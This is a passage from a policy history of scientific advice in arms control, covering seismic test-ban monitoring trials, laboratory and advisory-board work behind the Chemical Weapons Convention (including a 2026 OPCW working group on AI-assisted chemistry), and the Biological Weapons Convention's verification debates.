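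Recruiting countries was harder and took much longer than the group had expected, according to NORSAR's *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). Some joined only after another country offered money or technical help. The group had planned for 58 primary stations but had 43 by August 1996. Coverage was again uneven, with too many auxiliary stations in North America, Europe and Australia. Where coverage matched the plan, the network detected and located events about as well as theory predicted. Elsewhere the experts had to rely on theoretical models.

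The Conference on Disarmament's *Rapport du Groupe spécial d'experts scientifiques à la Conférence du désarmement* (1996) listed other faults. Each country had arranged its own link to Arlington, which was expensive and inefficient. The internet worked well for auxiliary stations but might not be secure or reliable enough for a treaty. The system also needed backup equipment, better estimates of depth and magnitude, and a way to prove that nobody had altered the data in transit. More surprisingly, some stations that fell short of the group's strict technical specifications had still contributed a great deal.

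### What the diplomats took and what they decided

Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. The group presented its plan early in the talks, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts* (1994), dated 25 March. It proposed a single international data centre, about 50 primary stations, 100 to 150 auxiliary stations, and a national data centre in each participating country. The treaty provides for one international centre, 50 primary stations and 120 auxiliary stations.

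The trial was therefore running while the diplomats wrote the rules it was testing. According to Ringdal and his co-authors, negotiators "drew heavily" on the group's results and on the scientists in its delegations. In the weapons laboratories' account, Pregenzer and Dreicer similarly credit hands-on experience in the group with supporting the treaty's verification text. Scientists also raised new problems in the negotiations. In 1994 the seismologist Paul Richards presented a paper by American experts on the difficulties posed by chemical explosions, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

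Dahlman says the 1978 design became the basis of the treaty's monitoring system. That is fair for the general plan of stations, links and central processing, but trials had changed most of the working parts by 1996. The negotiators also added networks to detect sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the atmosphere, and to collect radioactive particles and gases. They modelled these on the group's seismic network, although the group had not been allowed to study the other methods.

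Other parts of the system depended on political decisions, though the choice of stations was also partly technical. By August 1996 only 32 of the 50 primary stations in the draft treaty, and 38 of the 120 auxiliary ones, were taking part in the trial. Specialists had dropped many of the trial's auxiliary stations to spread the network more evenly. But the final list also came from talks in the negotiating committee, and no station can operate without its host government's consent. Once the list was clear, the group removed stations from the trial that were not on it and encouraged the missing countries to join.

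The diplomats also decided that the treaty organisation's staff would collect and analyse the data, but that member states would judge for themselves whether a suspicious event was a test. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, relies more on its own staff for such judgements. The treaty's rule favours countries with good seismologists and gives smaller countries a reason to train some.

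At least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council must approve an inspection. That number came from bargaining, like the ceiling of 20 inspections in the American instructions of 1961, and no seismic trial could have settled it either. The condition that 44 named states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect also came from bargaining. Nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, while the Arlington centre was still running.

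### Why the experts could work together

In 1959 the two sides had argued over instruments and stations after seeing the readings. The Group of Scientific Experts agreed on its procedures before each trial, and all participants had access to all the data. In 1984 the centres in Moscow and Washington worked from the same messages. If they had located an earthquake in different places, they could have retraced the steps to find out why.

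The trials also recorded mostly earthquakes, so an unusual reading rarely gave anyone grounds to accuse a country. In 1959 the disputed magnitudes had affected how many foreign inspectors the Soviet Union might have to admit, but in 1984 a Soviet seismologist could accept a format for reporting arrival times without conceding anything about inspectors. Dahlman notes that the group's work did not commit governments even to start negotiating.

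Continuity must have helped too. The group had only two chairmen in 20 years, both Swedish: Ulf Ericsson, who died in 1982, and then Dahlman. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR was scientific secretary throughout. Console remembers that Donald Springer, an American expert, invited everyone to a reception at his hotel once a session.

This explanation comes mostly from the group's own members, who had reason to think well of its methods. The group also had a much easier task than the scientists of 1959, because its narrow mandate left governments to decide whether the system was good enough for a treaty. That helped make agreement possible.

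### Did the end of the Cold War do the work?

A sceptic could argue that the experts co-operated because their governments had stopped being enemies, and the dates give this some support. Ringdal and his co-authors write of a "new atmosphere" in the group when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. In August 1986 the Soviet Union formally proposed exchanging Level II data, and the experts agreed on a trial with waveforms the following year. The 1984 trial had used one centre in each bloc and one in neutral Sweden. By 1995 Russia was taking part in a system whose only international centre was in Virginia, which the Soviet Union would probably have refused a decade earlier. Treaty negotiations that could use the group's basic design began only 16 years after the group produced it.

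But the experts had agreed on that design in 1978, and Conference on Disarmament records show that they adopted their third report unanimously in March 1984, when US–Soviet relations were very bad. The Soviet Union had walked out of talks on intermediate-range missiles four months earlier, and the Reagan administration was accusing it of breaking the 150-kiloton limit. Yet that autumn, Moscow and Washington ran data centres for the same trial. Shared procedures and a harmless subject can explain this cooperation, but better relations can't.

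The end of the Cold War seems to explain the treaty's timing and probably explains part of the growth in data sharing between countries. The rest of that growth came from better technology, since the communication links of the late 1970s could not have carried many seismic waveforms.

It is harder to say how much the group's 20 years of preparation mattered to the treaty. Dahlman himself says that methods for detecting low-frequency sound and radioactive noble gases were in their infancy when governments negotiated. No group had spent two decades testing those methods, but the diplomats included them anyway. This suggests that negotiators who want a treaty may accept a technology before anyone has proved it. On the other hand, these diplomats had a tested seismic network to copy, and underground tests were the hardest to detect. Without the group's trials, a government that disliked the treaty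 could have argued much more easily that nobody knew whether the monitoring would work.

### Working Group B in Vienna

The treaty is not in force, so a Preparatory Commission in Vienna has been building the monitoring system. In 1997 it set up Working Group A for administration and Working Group B for verification. Dahlman headed Working Group B until 2006, according to the Asan Institute, and many other members of the Group of Scientific Experts became delegates or joined the staff. The software from Arlington went to Vienna in stages, ending in 2002. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, from 2006 to 2017.

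Scientists in Working Group B advise national delegations or serve on them, and some also lead the group's technical work. The National Academies' *Review and Update of Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists Theodore Bowyer, a physicist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, as a technical adviser to American delegations in Geneva and Vienna and as chair of the working group's experts on radioactive traces. He had also been a scientific adviser in the Energy Department's nonproliferation policy office for several years.

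Norway gives most of these jobs to one institute, NORSAR, which runs the country's monitoring stations, represents it in Working Group B and advises the foreign ministry on suspicious events. NORSAR's assessments of the North Korean tests contained details that the staff in Vienna have no mandate to give member states. This arrangement makes the institute's advice easy to use, but it also makes the institute dependent on the ministry's funding, which shrank for many years before recovering to about its 1999 level in real terms.

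The Vienna staff have also looked for advice outside the delegations. In 2008 they started a project involving universities and other institutions, and the next year more than 600 people from 100 countries met to discuss over 200 studies. Seismologists had built many new stations of the same quality as the treaty's. Used together, these could monitor a given area far better than the treaty's network alone. Dahlman warns that a system whose design is fixed in a treaty can become obsolete as science outside the treaty advances.

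## 1973–2026: laboratories behind the Chemical Weapons Convention

While the seismologists were meeting in Geneva, the same conference was negotiating a ban on chemical weapons. Chemists had no standing group there like the Group of Scientific Experts, so most of the chemistry came from laboratories that individual governments ran or paid for. British laboratory scientists advised their own government in private, while their Finnish counterparts published their methods for every delegation to use.

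Negotiators agreed on the text of the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 1992, about twenty years after the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in April 1972 (Walker 2022, *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*). A preparatory commission then spent four years completing the negotiators' unfinished work and setting up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

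Negotiators needed chemists more for the treaty's inspections than for the ban itself. The treaty defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry or protection, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Walker calls this definition one of the negotiators' key achievements. Diplomats could write it without a list of poisons, and it covers chemicals nobody has invented yet. Inspectors do need lists, and the convention has three, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with hardly any use except as weapons, such as the nerve agent sarin. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that factories now use in bulk to make plastics. To draw up these lists, governments had to ask chemists which ingredients a weapons maker would need and how much of each ordinary industry consumed.

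### Porton Down and the Foreign Office

Porton Down, in Wiltshire, has studied chemical weapons since 1916. After Britain gave up its own chemical weapons in the 1950s, the laboratory turned to protection, including detectors, masks and medical treatment. It belonged to the Ministry of Defence, which passed the laboratory's advice to the negotiators. Few civilian scientists had its chemists' experience of how an agent is made, how it decays and what traces it leaves.

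The Foreign Office's Arms Control and Disarmament Research Unit specialised in treaties and negotiations. Walker joined it in March 1985, stayed until May 2020 and headed it for the last six years. He followed the convention from the middle of the talks to the investigations of chemical attacks in Syria, a period in which most diplomats would have changed posts many times. Unlike the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the unit's head had no legal right to advise the head of government. The unit could remind ministers and negotiators of what other states had said and accepted, but they still depended on the Ministry of Defence for the chemistry.

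Both kinds of knowledge came into the argument over challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspicious site in one state, made at the demand of another. The United States proposed a strong version in 1984, and the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987. Western governments then had to think seriously about foreign inspectors at their most secret sites.

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, British officials held practice challenge inspections at government and military sites, with one team playing the inspectors and another the hosts. They wanted to know whether inspectors could satisfy themselves that a site held no chemical weapons without learning its other secrets. They concluded that this was generally possible if the two teams negotiated what the inspectors would see. The convention contains rules of this kind, called managed access. Hosts may cover sensitive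 equipment, log off computers, or let inspectors choose some buildings at random. They may also insist that analysts test samples only for scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products, so that the results reveal nothing else about the site's work.

The trials gave Britain a reason to support intrusive inspections, since its officials had seen how to protect a secret site without refusing entry. But trials in which one government supplies both teams can't show how a determined cheat would exploit the covers and delays. The convention lets a host wait up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country before admitting them to the site. Real inspections had not answered the question by the convention's 25th anniversary in 2022, because no state had requested a challenge inspection. The voting rule doesn't explain this, since the OPCW's Executive Council can stop such an inspection only by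 a three-quarters majority, whereas a test-ban inspection needs a majority in favour.

Porton Down is now part of Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, which employs a principal adviser on arms control. Christopher Timperley described the work while in that post in *Science and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2022), an article for the website of the British embassy in The Hague, which houses the delegation to the OPCW. Dstl scientists support that delegation, take part in the OPCW's research and serve on its advisory board. In October 2026 Dstl and the ministry hosted a conference in London on destroying chemical weapons. According to the Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats*, the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, and Dstl's chief executive gave opening speeches. Such meetings let staff of a national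 laboratory speak directly to the treaty organisation outside formal negotiating sessions.

### Finland's Blue Books

The Finnish project began at the University of Helsinki in 1973 and became a permanent body, the Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN), in 1994. The foreign ministry provides most of its money. The ministry's undersecretary of state chaired the governing board whose term ran to March 2026, and the other members included two more ministry officials, university deans and professors, a laboratory chemist and an army colonel. Diplomats thus helped to oversee the laboratory, whereas in Britain the defence ministry stood between the diplomats and the laboratory.

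Between 1977 and 1994 the Finns published 22 volumes on analytical methods, known as the Blue Books, and presented them at the Geneva talks. According to VERIFIN's *Blue Book*, they covered general reports, the identification of warfare agents, trace analysis, standard procedures, computer techniques, training and comparison tests among laboratories. Finland did not become a full member of the Geneva conference until 1996, after the chemical negotiations had ended. Because it had no chemical weapons, other governments had little reason to suspect that it had chosen a method to suit its own arsenal.

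The series dealt with how to detect chemical weapons from the traces they leave. An inspector who finds no bomb may still find a contaminated wall, rubber seal or puddle. Sarin breaks down in water within days or weeks, but it leaves an acid that hardly any other substance produces. To find it, chemists extract the residue from the sample, separate the mixture and identify each part, often by mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses. Every step can go wrong, for example if a solvent fails to pick up the chemical or a harmless compound gives a similar signal. If two laboratories use different procedures and disagree, an accused state can cite whichever result it prefers.

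### One volume, from samples to procedures

The seventeenth volume, published in June 1992, reported a comparison test, or round robin. The organisers of such a test prepare samples with known contents, send matching portions to several laboratories, and compare each laboratory's findings with what the samples contain. If most laboratories miss the same chemical, the procedure probably needs changing, but if only one misses it, that laboratory may have made a mistake.

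For this test Finland coordinated laboratories from 15 countries, which tried out the procedures on samples made to resemble those from a military facility. The resulting report was the third volume on such an international experiment. In *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (Hynninen, 1992), Antti Hynninen, Finland's ambassador to the conference, asked the conference to circulate the report as an official document, and it did so three days later. He described the volume as a "joint contribution of all participating laboratories". Because the work was shared, governments whose laboratories had taken part could ask their own chemists whether the results were sound and didn't have to rely on Finland's word.

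The volume gave the detailed method along with the result, but it was issued only in English and in limited numbers, with further copies available from the Finnish mission. Few diplomats can have read it closely. It also appeared less than three months before the negotiators agreed on the convention's text, so it probably changed little of the wording. Chemists had more use for it afterwards. In 1993 the Finns published a round robin on water and soil samples, and in 1994 they ended the original series with a collection of recommended operating procedures. That year's publications also included a report on the first comparison test coordinated by the OPCW's provisional secretariat, which had taken over the method the Finns had used during the negotiations.

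The OPCW now designates laboratories that do well in its regular tests, and sends samples from an inspection to at least two of them. Walker, who spent his career in the British system, says that these laboratories have proved their "immense value" in repeated cases of chemical weapons use. Nobody can say how much of this would exist without the Blue Books, since any treaty with sampling would eventually have needed common procedures. But the Finns had worked on the problem for about 20 years before there was a secretariat to take it on.

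VERIFIN published modernised editions in 2011, 2017 and 2023. About 30 institutes, none of them Russian, contributed to the 1,293-page 2023 edition, including Dstl, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory and two Chinese military institutes.

### The US Army's laboratory at Edgewood

The US Army has run its main chemical weapons laboratory at Edgewood, Maryland, since the First World War. The Army also owned the American stockpile, which the convention required it to destroy. It finished in 2023. Edgewood's chemists had the same advantage as Porton Down's, and more recent experience of producing weapons. They also had a conflict of interest similar to that of the nuclear laboratories, at least during the negotiations.

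Edgewood's part in the treaty's technical work is easier to see than its influence on the American position. Its engineers built the mobile equipment that neutralised the most dangerous chemicals from Syria's declared stockpile aboard an American ship in 2014. It was also one of six American contributors to the 2023 Blue Book, along with the Livermore and Pacific Northwest laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a consulting firm. American and Chinese military chemists therefore helped to write the same manual while relations between their governments were poor. As in the seismologists' trials, they could agree on how to analyse a sample without having to agree on whom to blame for it.

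### The OPCW's advisory board

The OPCW also has a standing Scientific Advisory Board in The Hague. The director-general selects its 25 members from universities, research institutes, chemical companies and defence organisations, with a fair spread among the world's regions. They serve for at most six years and elect a chair every year. Each serves as an individual, not as a delegate. Timperley, who joined in 2013 and chaired the board from 2015 to 2018, wrote that this "separates the science from the politics".

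The separation had a hard test in 2018, when Porton Down identified the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury, and the British government blamed Russia. A scientist from Porton Down's parent organisation was then chairing the board. A Russian official could reasonably have questioned his independence, whatever his personal integrity. But the OPCW's finding on the chemistry did not depend on the board, because designated laboratories outside Britain also tested samples and confirmed Porton Down's identification.

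The board's regular work is slower. It tells the director-general about new science and writes a long report every five years, before member states meet to review the convention. It answers technical questions from the OPCW and coordinates temporary working groups, which the director-general sets up, each to study one subject with outside experts. One group, on chemical forensics, met at VERIFIN in June 2025, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Fifth Meeting* (2025). The board may advise on changes to the schedules only when a member state has proposed one.

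Advice reaches governments through the director-general. A working group's findings go to the Scientific Advisory Board, which passes recommendations to the director-general, who gives member states his or her view of them. The board's report on its thirty-ninth session is dated 4 April 2025. The director-general commented on 10 June in the OPCW's *Response to the Report of the Thirty-Ninth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2025), which went to the Executive Council for its meeting of 8–11 July, about three months after the report. States then decide what to adopt and what to pay for.

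The best example of scientific advice feeding into a treaty change concerns the Novichok family of nerve agents, to which the Salisbury agent belonged. Timperley says that the director-general asked the board about new types of nerve agent, and that states considered its advice during the first revision of the schedules, which took effect in 2020. This does not show how much the advice influenced them. Member states had made the proposals themselves, and the poisoning gave them an urgent reason to act that a scientific review alone would not have supplied. The revision brought the agents under the rules on declarations and inspections, but they were already illegal because the treaty's definition covered every toxic chemical.

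### The working group on AI

The board took up AI gradually. In 2012 it noted the growth of shared chemical databases, and in its 2018 review it gave a section to big data and AI. It held a two-day workshop in 2022, and in its 2023 review it urged the OPCW to watch AI-assisted chemistry closely. According to the OPCW (2025), at its 38th session in 2024 the board recommended a working group on the subject. In October that year the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the convention, with 190 participants from 46 member states.

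The group worked throughout 2025. Only three of its 15 members sat on the board. The others included academic chemists, an Austrian army officer and employees of Google DeepMind and Chemical.AI, which sells software for planning chemical syntheses. The group met twice in The Hague, once in Shanghai, and online every two weeks for most of the year, and heard 26 presentations. The European Union and the United States helped to pay for the work, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting. The group's report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026. All the members had agreed to its 16 recommendations.

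The group focused particularly on retrosynthesis software, which works backwards from a target molecule to simpler ingredients and suggests a series of reactions. Making a nerve agent has always required practical skill, suitable equipment and ingredients that governments watch. The group thought the software could reduce the time and expertise needed for planning. The group also looked at cloud laboratories, where customers send instructions over the internet and robots carry out the experiments. A RAND study had identified 15 organisations offering such services. If someone used the software with a cloud laboratory, the authorities might see no suspicious purchase of chemicals or equipment, because the customer would never handle either.

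Most of this was a warning about a trend. The group's terms of reference called for a review of current capabilities, not for experiments, so it relied on published studies and on what its members and guests knew. It cited a 2022 paper by Urbina and colleagues, who had altered a commercial drug-discovery model so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted to be very toxic, some of them related to known warfare agents. Those predictions may be wrong, and someone would still have to make the molecules to produce a weapon. The experiment also did not measure uplift, since it did not compare people working with and without the model.

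The recommendations were therefore mostly about preparation. The group wanted the OPCW's staff to follow developments in AI and automated laboratories, keep a list of companies selling synthesis software, and identify signs of misuse that national authorities could recognise, such as unusual queries or anonymous access to sensitive tools. A toxicologist or a drug company might produce some of the same signs, so the signs would need careful testing before anyone acted on them. Eight of the 16 recommendations dealt with the OPCW's own inspections, training and staffing. They included hiring data scientists and using software to read states' declarations of their chemical activities, with a human expert checking each record.

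The group's more delicate proposal was to use AI to search for new routes to known agents, especially routes that start from unscheduled ingredients. Inspectors could learn where the schedules have gaps, but a list of such routes would also be very useful to a weapons maker, so the OPCW would have to keep it secret. The OPCW also could not close a gap by itself, because a member state would have to propose a change to the schedules before the board could advise on it.

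Software companies know their own tools best, as the weapons laboratories knew warheads, but they also have an interest in light rules. Chemical.AI provided both a member and a guest speaker, and the group proposed raising awareness among firms like it and encouraging them to check their users. But these proposals may have been mild because the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, as the group acknowledged.

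No member or listed guest speaker came from an AI safety institute. The group described the British institute in two lines as an example of a national initiative. It made more use of the American one, citing its draft guidance on preventing the misuse of AI models as a source for some of the warning signs. Because the guidance was already public, the group could cite it in a treaty body's report without anyone clearing it for that purpose. But it was general guidance for developers and contained no measurement of what a particular model could do for a would-be chemist.

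The group also used AI to write its report. It credited Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, with combining members' contributions over several months. It said that human experts reviewed the text throughout, but they missed at least one error. The glossary describes a large language model as a program that imitates human experts with "knowledge bases and inference rules", which defines an expert system, a much older technology. The mistake doesn't affect the chemistry, but a delegation without its own AI specialists would probably not notice it.

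In an April 2026 presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, the board's secretary, Peter Hotchkiss, and the group's vice-chair, Hajar Mousannif, said the group had assessed AI from a purely scientific viewpoint and left political considerations to the director-general and member states. The Group of Scientific Experts had also separated science from politics, and doing so made agreement easier in both cases.

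In 2025, before the report came out, the OPCW funded several research projects in an AI competition, and Dstl's team worked on software to match samples of warfare agents by their mass-spectrometry signatures, according to *Using existing open-source data* (2025), a reposted announcement. The team suggested that the OPCW use the results when choosing chemical detection tools.

Member states have so far responded in general terms. Britain welcomed the board's recommendations on emerging technologies in its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In July, Dallafior took over from the director-general who had set up the group. She opened her first annual conference of member states on 23 November, with changes to the 2027 budget on that day's agenda, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*. The budget matters because hiring AI specialists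 and building new software cost money.

The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, which oversees British industry's compliance with the convention, published Britain's speech as *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In it, the delegation warned that AI "may also alter proliferation risks" and said the OPCW should anticipate the changes instead of reacting to them. It supported the revised budget, mainly for restoring industrial inspections to 241 and for work in Syria. It did not mention the working group, any of its 16 recommendations or the British AI institute. The delegation pointed to the 2028 review conference as the occasion for substantial reform of verification, by which time the AI models the group discussed will be about three years old.

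## 1991–2026: scientific advice in the Biological Weapons Convention

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention has no list of substances to check and no organisation to send inspectors. Since 1991 its members have argued over whether anyone could check compliance at all.

The difficulty lies partly in the biology. The convention permits work with germs and toxins for peaceful purposes but bans the same work for hostile ones. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters and strains, so inspectors who found a dangerous organism would still have to work out why it was there. Because germs multiply, a government could also keep a few vials instead of a stockpile and grow more when it wanted them.

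### VEREX and its 21 measures

In September 1991 the convention's third review conference asked government experts to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint. The United States doubted that compliance could be verified, but it agreed to the study. The group, known as VEREX and chaired by the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, met four times in Geneva between March 1992 and September 1993.

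The experts drew up a list of 21 measures. Some could be carried out from a distance, such as following scientific publications, collecting data on trade and production, requiring governments to declare certain sites, and watching from satellites. Others took place on site, where inspectors could look around, interview staff, identify key equipment, audit records, take samples and carry out medical examinations. They could also leave instruments or personnel at a site to monitor it continuously.

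Governments had given the experts six criteria. For each measure they had to consider:

- how much information it would provide, and what it would miss
- whether it could tell banned work from permitted work
- whether it could resolve doubts about compliance
- what technology, staff and equipment it needed
- its financial, legal, safety and organisational implications
- its effect on research, industry and commercial secrets

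Sampling did well on some criteria and poorly on others. A sample can identify an organism precisely, but a government with a few days' warning may have cleaned the plant. The anthrax bacterium also lives naturally in the soil of many countries, so finding it may not indicate a weapons program. A sample might also reveal a company's valuable production strain.

VEREX agreed that no single measure could show whether a state was breaking the convention. It also found that some measures would work better together, because one could direct inspectors to the right place and another could help explain what they found there. VEREX concluded that some of the measures would strengthen the convention.

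A calculation with invented figures shows why combining measures helps. Suppose that two out of 1,000 facilities are making weapons, and that a measure flags 90 per cent of the guilty facilities and 5 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 52 facilities, of which 50 would be innocent. If a second, independent measure with the same accuracy then checked those 52, only about four would remain under suspicion, and one or two of them would be guilty. The second measure would add little if it made the same mistakes as the first, for example if both mistook vaccine plants for weapons plants.

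United Nations inspectors in Iraq were meanwhile showing that the approach could work. Trade data showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria, than its hospitals could have used. The inspectors pressed Iraqi officials to account for it, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But these inspectors had much stronger powers than any treaty would have given them, and they still needed four years to get the admission.

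VEREX's judgements were mostly qualitative, and it ran no joint trials like those of the seismologists' Group of Scientific Experts. Governments learned that several measures would be useful, but not how often a given combination would detect a violation or wrongly implicate a compliant laboratory.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

A special conference of the members considered the VEREX report in September 1994 and created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding agreement. Tóth chaired this group too. It began work in January 1995, and in March 2001 he gave delegations a complete draft protocol of about 210 pages.

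Under the draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. An international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and could have investigated suspected breaches. The draft combined several of the VEREX measures, though negotiators had weakened some of them.

On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support the draft protocol and that redrafting could not fix it. He said the protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a government that wanted biological weapons. He also said that visits and declarations would endanger American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information. American officials also worried that other countries would use the protocol to attack controls on the export of sensitive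 equipment. The negotiations stopped. That December the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year.

Graham Pearson, a former director of Porton Down, and two British academics, Malcolm Dando and Nicholas Sims, disputed the American case against the protocol. Like other critics of that case, they argued that the protocol should be compared with the existing convention, which had no inspectors, and not with a perfect system. They said visits would make cheating riskier and more expensive even if they did not expose every cheat, and that the managed-access rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention had shown how a host could protect its secrets. Critics also pointed out that American negotiators had worked to narrow the declarations and visits that the United States now called inadequate.

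The American objections partly conflicted, because more intrusive visits would have found more but also put more secrets at risk. Still, the worry about biodefence was real. In September 2001 American reporters revealed that, to study the threat, US agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. International visitors might have asked awkward questions about such projects, which critics saw as a reason to allow the visits.

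### Did the technical advice fail?

Mahley's statement that the protocol would not verify the convention did not contradict the VEREX experts' finding that some measures would strengthen it. How much certainty a country needs, and how much secrecy it will give up to get it, are political questions, as was the size of secret test that the United States could tolerate in 1958.

In that sense, the American government overruled the advice. Most other governments had the same report and were willing to keep negotiating, including Britain, which also had a biodefence programme and a large drugs industry.

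After 1993 several governments held practice visits at their own sites and reported that inspectors could do useful work without exposing secrets. As in the British trials for the chemical treaty, one government usually supplied both the inspecting and host teams. The seismologists could tell diplomats how small an event their network had detected, but the biologists had no comparable figure. A joint trial at American, Russian and European plants might have produced one, and would have made it harder to argue that visits were useless. It probably wouldn't have changed the decision, because no trial could have removed the objection about biodefence secrets.

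### Porton Down's biologists

Pearson ran Porton Down from 1984 to 1995, including all of VEREX. The laboratory had taken over Britain's biological defence work after a separate microbiological establishment on the site closed in 1979. Its biologists knew which organisms were suitable for weapons, how easily they could be grown and, from their own work, what protective research involved.

Some of them had also seen foreign programmes. David Kelly, who headed microbiology at Porton Down, visited Soviet laboratories with a British and American team in January 1991 and led the first United Nations biological inspection in Iraq that August. An adviser with that experience could tell diplomats what a hostile host does during a visit, which nobody could learn from practice inspections at friendly sites. Britain submitted working papers to VEREX on its practice inspections, including one at a pharmaceutical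 pilot plant.

Porton Down had an interest in opposing inspections, because a biodefence laboratory would have been one of the first places they covered. Pearson's support for inspections therefore deserves more weight than the American nuclear laboratories' opposition to a test ban, which served those laboratories' interests, though he was also supporting his government's policy. He could be blunter about the American rejection in 2001 because he had left government service.

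Defence science laboratories have continued to advise delegations since 2001. Britain has submitted working papers on new developments in the life sciences to later BWC meetings, but other delegations can't see how much Dstl, Porton Down's successor, contributed to the papers. Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory has been more visible. Since 2014 it has held regular workshops on the convergence of chemistry and biology and published reports on them that any delegation can read.

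### Who sat in the delegations in 2025

Participant lists give a rough measure of who brings technical knowledge to the meetings. The table sorts the members of five delegations. It uses the BWC Working Group's list for its August 2025 session and the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Provisional list of participants* (2025) for the annual meeting on 15–17 December. "Diplomats" includes everyone from a foreign ministry or a Geneva mission, including lawyers, interns and interpreters. "Laboratories" means defence science laboratories and, for the United States, an Energy Department laboratory.

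| Delegation | Meeting | Diplomats | Laboratories | Health bodies | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | August | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 14 |
| | December | 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
| United States | August | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| | December | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Netherlands | August | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| | December | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Russia | August | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| | December | 10 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 24 |
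| Switzerland | August | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| | December | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Diplomats made up 30 of the 50 people in August and 37 of the 66 in December. Britain and Switzerland relied on defence laboratories for technical advisers. In August, Sweden also sent two scientists from its defence research agency, and Portugal sent two from a biological defence laboratory. The Netherlands sent someone from its public health institute each time. Russia drew on its health ministry, a federal medical agency, and its consumer-protection service, which also handles epidemics.

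Neither list includes anyone from an AI safety institute in any delegation. AI companies were better represented, but not in government delegations. In December, Anthropic's head of global affairs and the executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, were registered with INHR, a non-governmental organisation. So was a researcher from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research. In August, the founder of Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, came with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation. People registered this way can talk to delegates in the corridors and speak at side events, but they have no part in agreeing the text.

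The lists also show that advisers stay with the subject. Five of Britain's 12 delegates in December, including one Dstl biologist, had also attended in August, as had all six Swiss delegates. Jonathan Forman, the American science adviser from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, attended both meetings and had earlier been secretary to the chemical weapons advisory board.

This count has limits because the job details in the lists are unreliable. The August list places one Russian expert in the foreign ministry, and the December list places her in the health ministry. The two Swiss advisers appear under Spiez Laboratory in August but only under its parent office in December, and the December list also omits Forman's laboratory, so the table uses the August employers for all three. The December list does not give a ministry for two British officials from a joint arms-control centre, so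 the table counts them under "Others". Russia's defence ministry experts may work in laboratories. Ten of Saudi Arabia's 14 delegates in December are listed only as members, and one Ugandan delegate is also listed with a non-governmental organisation.

Two meetings in one year also cannot show a trend, especially because an annual meeting attracts more senior officials than a drafting session. The count can show that the AI institutes had no regular seat at these meetings, but not that they had no influence behind the scenes.

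AI came up in the discussions anyway. The Working Group's chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, mentioned recent reports of scientists using AI to design viruses unknown in nature when he opened the August 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to understand them. The convention has no scientific body that could check those reports.

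### The proposed advisory mechanism

The 2022 review conference agreed that the convention should have a mechanism to review scientific developments and advise the members on them, on the condition that the BWC Working Group recommend how to set it up. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats this condition. The group has spent more than three years on that recommendation and its other tasks.

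Governments first had to choose between a small board, like the one in The Hague, and a body open to everyone. A small board can write a coherent report, but members without a seat may distrust it. An open body avoids that distrust but may struggle to write a coherent report. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, describes a compromise with two bodies, which the draft calls the Review Group and the Reporting Committee. The first is open-ended, for broad participation, and the second is smaller and does technical work. Temporary working groups could study particular subjects, and the experts would serve as individuals.

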